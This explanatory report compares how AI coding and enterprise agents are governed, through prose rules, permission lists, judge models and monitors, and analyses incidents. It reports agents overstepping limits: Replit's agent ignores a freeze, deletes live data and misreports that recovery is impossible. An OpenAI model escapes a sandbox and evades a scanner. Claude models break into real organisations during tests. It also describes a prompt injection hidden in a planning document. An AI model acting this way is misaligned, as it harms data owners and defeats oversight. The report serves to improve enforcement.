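Google's semantic governance policies, which are in preview, also start from English sentences, but the sentences are not translated. Google Cloud states that a language model evaluates each rule "as expressed" at run time. An administrator or a compliance team writes the rule and applies it to all of an agent's tools or to one tool. The rule can also name a single argument.

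When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts the response and sends the call to the judge, along with the rules, the conversation and the tool descriptions. The judge checks whether the call complies with the rules and fits what the user asked for. Unless the call passes both checks, the gateway replaces it with a denial and a reason. The check against the user's request is on by default and works even if nobody has written any rules.

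Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's main example, an agent for a finance team. The agent can search a shared drive, read files, send e-mail and delete drafts. Its one rule is that until the company publishes its earnings, unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority".

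| Proposed call | Complies with the rule? | Fits the request? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-mail the results to the company's controller | yes | yes | allow |
| e-mail them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address | no | not needed for the verdict | deny |
| delete the drafts in a "Forecasts" folder, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | the rule doesn't cover deletion | no | deny |

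Ordinary code could compare the addresses in the investor e-mail with example.com. It would have much more trouble telling whether a message contains unreleased results, especially if the agent has paraphrased them. A company that used only code might have to block all outside e-mail until the announcement. The judge allows a narrower rule. Unlike an address check, though, the judge needs the clause about non-disclosure agreements, urgency and seniority, because a language model might accept such excuses.

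A fixed permission list has the same problem with deletion as with `send_money`, because neither permitting nor forbidding the tool suits every task. The judge can take the request into account, as Conseca and Sapien do, without anyone writing a policy for the task. However, the gateway also sends the judge the conversation history. If that history includes the text of the planning document, the attacker can address the judge as well as the agent.

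Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security, warns that the engine's verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. She recommends a dry run before enforcement. In a dry run, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the engine records its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing, so the company can see which calls the engine would have blocked and reword its rules. AWS offers a similar log-only mode for its deterministic engine. A trial run with a judge has to test whether the model applies the rule consistently, as well as whether the rule is right, so a clean trial is weaker evidence about the next call than it would be with Cedar.

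Sehrawat also advises companies to include in the agent's instructions any facts that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, because the judge doesn't look them up. The judge also doesn't evaluate responses that a model streams piece by piece, so an agent has to call its model without streaming for the responses to be checked.

In another of Google's examples, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The judge refuses when the user simply asks to start the campaign, but allows the call when the user writes that a named vice-president has approved the budget of 50,000 dollars, which Google Cloud treats as documented approval. Nobody asks the vice-president, so a user could start the campaign by lying. The Dogwood rule for share sales instead checks the recorded result of an approval tool. Such checks are easy to code when approvals are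 recorded, although Google lists checking approvals before submitting an invoice among the rules that are too complex to hard-code. A judge is more useful when approvals exist only in conversation.

Google and AWS both advise people writing prose rules to replace words such as "reasonable" with numbers and to name the tool or action the rule covers. One of Google's recommended rules limits a cloud server to two regions and 72 hours. That rule could also be written in the policy language Cedar, and a policy engine would apply it the same way every time. Following the advice closely therefore reduces a prose rule's need for a judge.

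### The layers side by side

GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature, lets administrators decide for each user role whether agents can read, write or delete freely, only after asking, or not at all. Databricks, which sells a data platform, lets customers write a rule either as a function in the database language SQL or as criteria for a judge model. Enforcement is deterministic if they write a function and probabilistic if they use a judge model.

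In the table below, the rows for Codex, Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor are based on the UCLA survey, and the other rows are based on the makers' documentation. "Static" means a rule's text normally stays the same from one session to the next.

| Layer | Author | Granularity | Enforcement | Representation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code instruction file | user or project team | anything prose can describe | self-compliance | prose | session |
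| Claude Code permission rules | user or project team | tool or argument | deterministic check in the harness | permission list | static, but editable during the run |
| Claude Code hooks | developer | whatever the code tests | framework hook | program code | static |
| Claude Code managed settings | administrator | tool or argument, and which other rules count | deterministic check in the harness | configuration file | static |
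| Claude Code sandbox | user or administrator | files and network | operating system | configuration | session |
| Claude Code auto mode | Anthropic, with additions by users and organisations | one action in its context | judge model | built-in rules and settings | static |
| Codex rules | developer | tool | deterministic engine | configuration file | static |
| Copilot CLI flags | end user | tool | deterministic engine | permission list | session |
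| Gemini CLI rules | developer | argument | deterministic engine | configuration file | static |
| Cursor rules file | end user | prose instructions by topic | self-compliance | prose | session |
| Cursor admin policy | administrator | tool or resource | platform | configuration | static |
| AgentCore Policy | developer, security or compliance team | user, tool, argument or sequence | deterministic engine | policy language, optionally drafted from prose | static, often stateful |
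| Google's written rules | administrator or compliance team | agent, tool or argument | judge model | prose | static |
| Google's check against the request | end user, by making the request | one call | judge model | prose | new for each request |

The two Google rows describe the same product and the same judge, but their authors and timing differ. When a user asks for something, the request becomes a policy for Google's judge, even if the user has never heard of policies. Compliance staff are among the most privileged authors, yet Google's product enforces their prose only probabilistically. With Amazon's product, the same staff could write nearly the same sentence and have an engine apply it.

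### When layers conflict

If one rule permits an action and another forbids it, most of these products block the action. Claude Code checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and stops at the first match. If a user allows every shell command but denies `curl *`, the agent therefore can't run `curl`. A hook can refuse a call by itself, but its approval doesn't override a deny rule. Deny rules also apply in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and Claude Code checks them before the auto mode classifier, so a manipulated classifier can't permit what they forbid.

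Cedar also lets a prohibition override a permission. When no rule matches a call, Cedar refuses it, whereas Claude Code may prompt the user, send the call to the classifier or run it, depending on the mode.

According to a third-party summary by Arantic, the classifier applies absolute prohibitions first, then ordinary prohibitions and their exceptions. A user can override an ordinary prohibition by describing the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" is too general to count as permission to delete a particular branch.

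Administrators rank above users, but this differs from a prohibition overriding a permission because an administrator can also remove a user's prohibitions. In a sample configuration from Anthropic, an administrator blocks the agent from reading two sets of secret files, switches off the bypass mode, and has Claude Code ignore all permission rules from users and projects. If an employee had denied the agent access to a folder of private notes, that protection would disappear unless the administrator added it again. ActPlane avoids this problem by letting each party add prohibitions, but an administrator then can't remove a user's rule that interferes with legitimate work.

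Prose rules leave more to interpretation. Google Cloud tells rule writers to make sure that rules for the whole agent don't contradict rules for one tool, as they would if the two set different spending limits. Its semantic rules can't grant access that the ordinary access controls refuse.

Model makers also publish an order of priority for instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts its hard rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. If a shop tells its agent never to offer more than a 10 per cent discount and a customer insists on 20, the agent's model is supposed to follow the shop. This resembles an administrator's rank over a user, but it works only if the model recognises the conflict and obeys. A shop that needs the limit to hold would also set the tool that issues discounts to reject anything above 10 per cent.

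### What instruction files ask for

The study of 64 projects in *ActPlane* gives some idea of how much of an instruction file a product could move into a stronger layer. The files date from May 2026 and come from projects with a median of about 20,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. They contain 1,361 rules, which fall into four groups according to what a checker would need:

| What a checker needs | Share of rules | Example |
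|---|---|---|
| one command, file access or network connection | 29% | never push directly to the main branch |
| a record of earlier events | 16% | run all tests before committing |
| the contents of files | 38% | prefer `const` to `let` |
| an understanding of meaning | 17% | explain your reasoning before making changes |

A permission list that examines one call at a time could cover the 29 per cent. A hook that remembers earlier calls could also cover some of the 16 per cent, and part of the 38 per cent if it inspects the text the agent writes to files. These are upper limits, because checks on tool calls miss indirect violations, such as a `git push` run from inside a script.

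Far fewer rules, roughly 70 of the 1,361 (5 per cent), could be copied straight into a permission list. Of the 1,127 rules that software could check, 26.4 per cent (about 298) name everything they refer to. These include 42 per cent of the rules about file contents (about 218) and 5 per cent of the rules about earlier events (about 11), which leaves roughly 70 rules about single events.

Rules about order or data flow are less common than rules about single events, but 81 per cent of the projects have at least one. Most concern routine development work, such as updating the documentation when a program's behaviour changes. A product that can only match patterns in individual calls can't enforce these rules, so most projects have at least one rule it can't enforce. This helps explain why programmers who have permission rules and hooks still keep long prose files.

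### How people use approvals

Approval prompts let a person stop an agent's action before it happens, but people nearly always say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 3 per cent of requests to permit an individual action and 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. The difference doesn't prove that users are careless with individual actions, since most of those actions may be harmless and users may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

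Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule in their settings allowing some shell commands. It adds that 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent allow a whole interpreter, as in `Bash(python:*)`. An agent that may run any Python program can do almost anything, so allowing an interpreter is nearly equivalent to allowing any command. The wording leaves unclear whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone with a rule has in effect allowed everything. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of all active users have done so.

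Sixty-two per cent of Claude Code users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. So the list of layers that Claude Code offers doesn't reliably show how much protection a typical session has.

More direct evidence comes second-hand from *Claude Code Auto Mode* (Ahmed, 2026), a developer's blog post that cites an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers. People caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Anthropic was testing its own product, and these rates don't count the harmless commands that each would block. But the gap is very large, and it agrees with what users' settings suggest.

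Ahmed dates the change of default to August 2026. He also describes how his own permission list had grown to dozens of entries, each added when he stopped reading and clicked "allow". When Claude Code enters auto mode, it drops rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, so that the classifier checks those calls. Qwen Code, another programming agent, does the same and restores the broad rules when the user leaves the mode, according to its *Auto Mode* documentation. In both products, a judge model replaces deterministic permissions that had become too loose to be useful, since a more reliable mechanism doesn't help if its rules allow nearly everything.

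### Which findings of "zero in production" still hold

The UCLA survey reported that several mechanisms appeared in research papers but in none of the 21 products it examined. Some of these findings are out of date, and at least one missed a product already on sale.

**Checking actions against the user's request.** The survey's count of zero for this check is out of date. Google's semantic governance now does it by default, although it is only in preview. Android Central's *Google’s new model stops Gemini from going rogue in Chrome* describes a model in Google's browser that compares each of the agent's actions with the user's intent. The model receives only metadata about the action, not the content of web pages, so text planted on a page can't reach it directly.

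Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 products and found none that automatically approved safe actions and held back risky ones. Claude Code's auto mode now does roughly this, and it is the default on several plans. One of the survey's arguments for keeping people involved was that all 21 products had independently settled on mechanisms that depend on people, such as approvals, scope limits or written policies. Auto mode weakens that argument because, although people can still set rules, a model makes many of the decisions that users used to make.

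**Rules written by a language model.** The survey should have found at least one product in this category. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced on 3 March, before the survey's April cut-off, that customers could have English converted to Cedar policies. A person still has to put each draft into force, but the survey's category includes generated policies that a person reviews.

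**Policies that change during the run.** Under a broad definition, some products have these. Claude Code users can edit permissions between tool calls, and Chrome limits its agent to sites connected with the current task. None of the products described here has a language model write formal rules for each task and ordinary code enforce them, as Conseca and Sapien do. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* announces that Google's policy engine uses Conseca's design. The engine shares Conseca's aim of judging a call by its context, but Google's documentation describes a judge that applies prose rules directly, so it lacks the deterministic enforcement in Conseca's design.

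**Trust labels that follow data.** None of these products has users attach labels that spread as the agent copies and combines information. Claude Code's list of trusted domains and repositories comes closest, but it identifies only the sources and doesn't track the data that comes from them. This evidence is consistent with the survey's finding.

The survey's claim that end users have "no on-ramp" to reliable enforcement is only partly out of date. AgentCore translates prose into Cedar rules that an engine applies, and AWS offers this to "non-technical users", who don't need to know Cedar. But someone must first set up a gateway and a policy engine, and AWS intends the feature for an organisation's developers and its security, compliance and operations teams. An employee who only uses the agent can't add a rule unless the organisation gives them access.

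Claude Code users do have that right on their own machines. Because the permission rules are in an ordinary text file, users could ask the agent to turn a sentence into a rule, but they would be relying on the agent to write its own limits and would have to check the result. The easiest way to create a deterministic rule is still to click the "don't ask again" button, which requires no writing or programming. Each click gives the agent one more permission.

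## What incident reports show

Product manuals describe how rules should work. Incident reports cover occasions when something went wrong, and some are detailed enough to show which rule people were relying on and why it didn't hold. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 involve four kinds of failure:

- An ignored rule applied to the action, but the agent broke it.
- An over-broad permission covered harmful actions as well as the ones its author had in mind. A prohibition that covers too little has the same effect.
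- An assumed boundary is one that people relied on but nobody had configured.
- A missing rule is one that nobody wrote.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit's agent builds apps from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had been using it for nine days when it deleted the database that held his app's live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

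Lemkin had given the agent clear rules. He told it in an instruction file called `replit.md` to make no changes without his explicit permission and to show him every proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. He had also declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the rules were all in prose and relied on the agent to follow them. SaaStr maintains that users had no way to enforce a freeze on Replit.

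The agent also had write access to the live data, because Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app. SaaStr admits that its team had never imagined this setup. The deletion therefore involved three failures: the agent ignored Lemkin's rule, Replit gave the agent too much access, and the team assumed that test data and live data were separate.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues mention only the permission. They trace the deletion to an "over-broad sandbox configuration" and use it to illustrate how permissions grow as users keep clicking "always allow". Other accounts support the claim that access was too broad, but not that it grew this way, since the shared database was Replit's standard design and nobody had to click anything to widen the agent's access. The survey's only source for the incident is a Replit blog post. A summary by Plushcap, a site that indexes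 company blogs, lists the security features in that post but no cause for the deletion. The ignored freeze would have been a better example, though for a different argument in the survey, that a prose rule amounts to asking the agent to promise to behave.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty, and many news reports repeated this. But it gave this explanation afterwards, in answer to his questions, and it also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, which he did, according to Fortune (2025).

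Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced remedies on 20 July. In the same post, quoted by NDTV, he promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit had chosen its main remedies before finishing its investigation. The company began giving each app separate development and production databases, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. By default, the agent can reach only the development database. Replit also improved its restore tools, gave the agent access to their documentation, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss an app but not change it.

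Separate databases would have protected the live data even if the agent had ignored every instruction, but they don't enforce a freeze, because the agent can still change code the user told it to leave alone. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode fully solves this either. The mode would work as a freeze while the user only wants to talk, but not if the agent has to keep working on one part of the app while another stays frozen.

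### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions are to submit on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, got out of a sandbox OpenAI had set up to block outside access, and made a public submission.

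OpenAI's instruction was ignored, but it conflicted with an instruction from another author. A human employee would probably have understood that "only to Slack" ruled out GitHub. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which may have contributed, though OpenAI doesn't make that connection.

The sandbox doesn't fit any of the four kinds of failure. OpenAI had configured a boundary, but it had a flaw. The UCLA survey ranks this kind of isolation highest among enforcement methods, but the ranking assumes the mechanism is built correctly. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step when they couldn't get out, so the sandbox had seemed to work. A boundary with no known breaches may be strong, or the agents inside it may not have been persistent enough to find a flaw.

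In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem, and the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model got around it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable when the sequence as a whole is not. The scanner checked only single actions, so the agent in effect had an overly broad permission to combine them. A rule may also have been missing, since OpenAI doesn't mention any instruction against using other systems' solutions.

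OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it to a limited group:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to keep following instructions over long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The training strengthens self-compliance, while the monitor changes granularity and enforcement. OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of software the monitor is, but looking for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint probably requires a judge model. In the private solutions case, the model told the user and wrote in its reasoning that it meant to get around the scanner. A model that didn't reveal its aims would be harder to catch.

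To test the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but gives no numbers. It notes that a replayed task doesn't always go wrong in the same way. OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity, including one where the model tried to log in to other employees' machines. OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but this result depends partly on what the monitor can detect.

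A monitor that pauses a session can also act too late. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. Any action that would publish information therefore needs a check before it takes effect.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular, which provided the test environment. In six runs, three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

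The most serious incident involved a company whose web domain had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining incident, an internal research model compromised a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

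The main failure was relying on the network to enforce a boundary that nobody had configured it to enforce. The sentence about internet access only describes the environment and doesn't forbid anything, though it looks like a rule. Because the description was false, it also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

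The prompt also had no rule limiting where the model could look. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed the systems it could attack. This is plausible but untested, and models often break written rules in experiments. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and still carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, which a list of permitted systems would have contradicted.

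Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in its released products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks, but it doesn't describe testing this. Without them, containment depended almost entirely on the network.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of the problem in its review. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its vendors more rigorously, and it is discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the open network connection well, but not Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

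### How the cases came to light

Lemkin documented his experiment on social media as it happened, but the Anthropic incidents could easily have stayed unknown. The earliest was in April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic started looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The number of published incidents therefore depends heavily on who searches their records and who publishes what they find.

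Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. It doesn't state how many of those runs had an open internet connection, so this figure isn't the failure rate of any rule.

Successful blocks are even less visible. OpenAI mentions earlier models' failed attempts to reach GitHub only because a later model succeeded. Incident reports can show that an enforcement method sometimes fails, but a count of incidents can't show which method fails least often. To compare methods, we would also need to know how often each was used and how many harmful actions it stopped.

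Most explanations of what caused the incidents come from the companies involved, which have a stake in their own public image. OpenAI presents its incident as support for releasing models gradually under supervision. Anthropic emphasises that its newest model was the one that stopped, though it cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Press coverage doesn't necessarily add an independent source. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), for example, relies on Anthropic's own post.

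Details also disappear as others retell a case. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident database entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breach to misconfigured test environments but omits the lack of limits on where the models could look. Anyone counting causes from this summary would record one instead of two.

### Would changing one choice have been enough?

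| What happened | A change that would have prevented it | A change that might have |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted live data | no write access to the live database | a clearer or more prominent freeze instruction |
| OpenAI's model published its results | a sandbox without the flaw | removing the conflicting GitHub instruction |
| OpenAI's model went after private solutions | no route to the stored solutions | a monitor that reviews the whole sequence |
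| Claude models broke into real organisations | no route to the internet | a list of permitted targets in the prompt |

Every change in the middle column puts a barrier outside the model, so better enforcement would have been enough in each case. This is mostly a matter of logic, since an agent can't delete data it can't reach. The changes in the last column still rely on a model's compliance or judgement, but some might have worked. For example, without the contest's instruction, OpenAI's model would have had no obvious reason to post to GitHub.

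Writing a new policy for each task wouldn't reliably have helped because, as Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge, a vague request leads to a broad policy. "Build me an app" is vague, and Anthropic's prompt asked for a break-in without limiting the targets. A policy based on either request could easily have permitted the harmful actions.

Replit's main remedy changed all five choices. Lemkin's rule was a prose instruction that he gave while working with the agent. It covered every change and relied on the agent to comply. Replit replaced it with a permanent configuration that the company wrote and the platform enforces, and that covers one database. A freeze switch that the user turns on and the platform enforces would have changed only the rule's form and enforcement. Lemkin would still have set the rule and decided what to freeze and when.

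OpenAI had less freedom with its scanner. It wanted to stop harmful sequences of individually acceptable steps, which requires a check that keeps track of earlier steps. To apply the rule to sequences instead of single steps, OpenAI also had to change how it enforced the rule.
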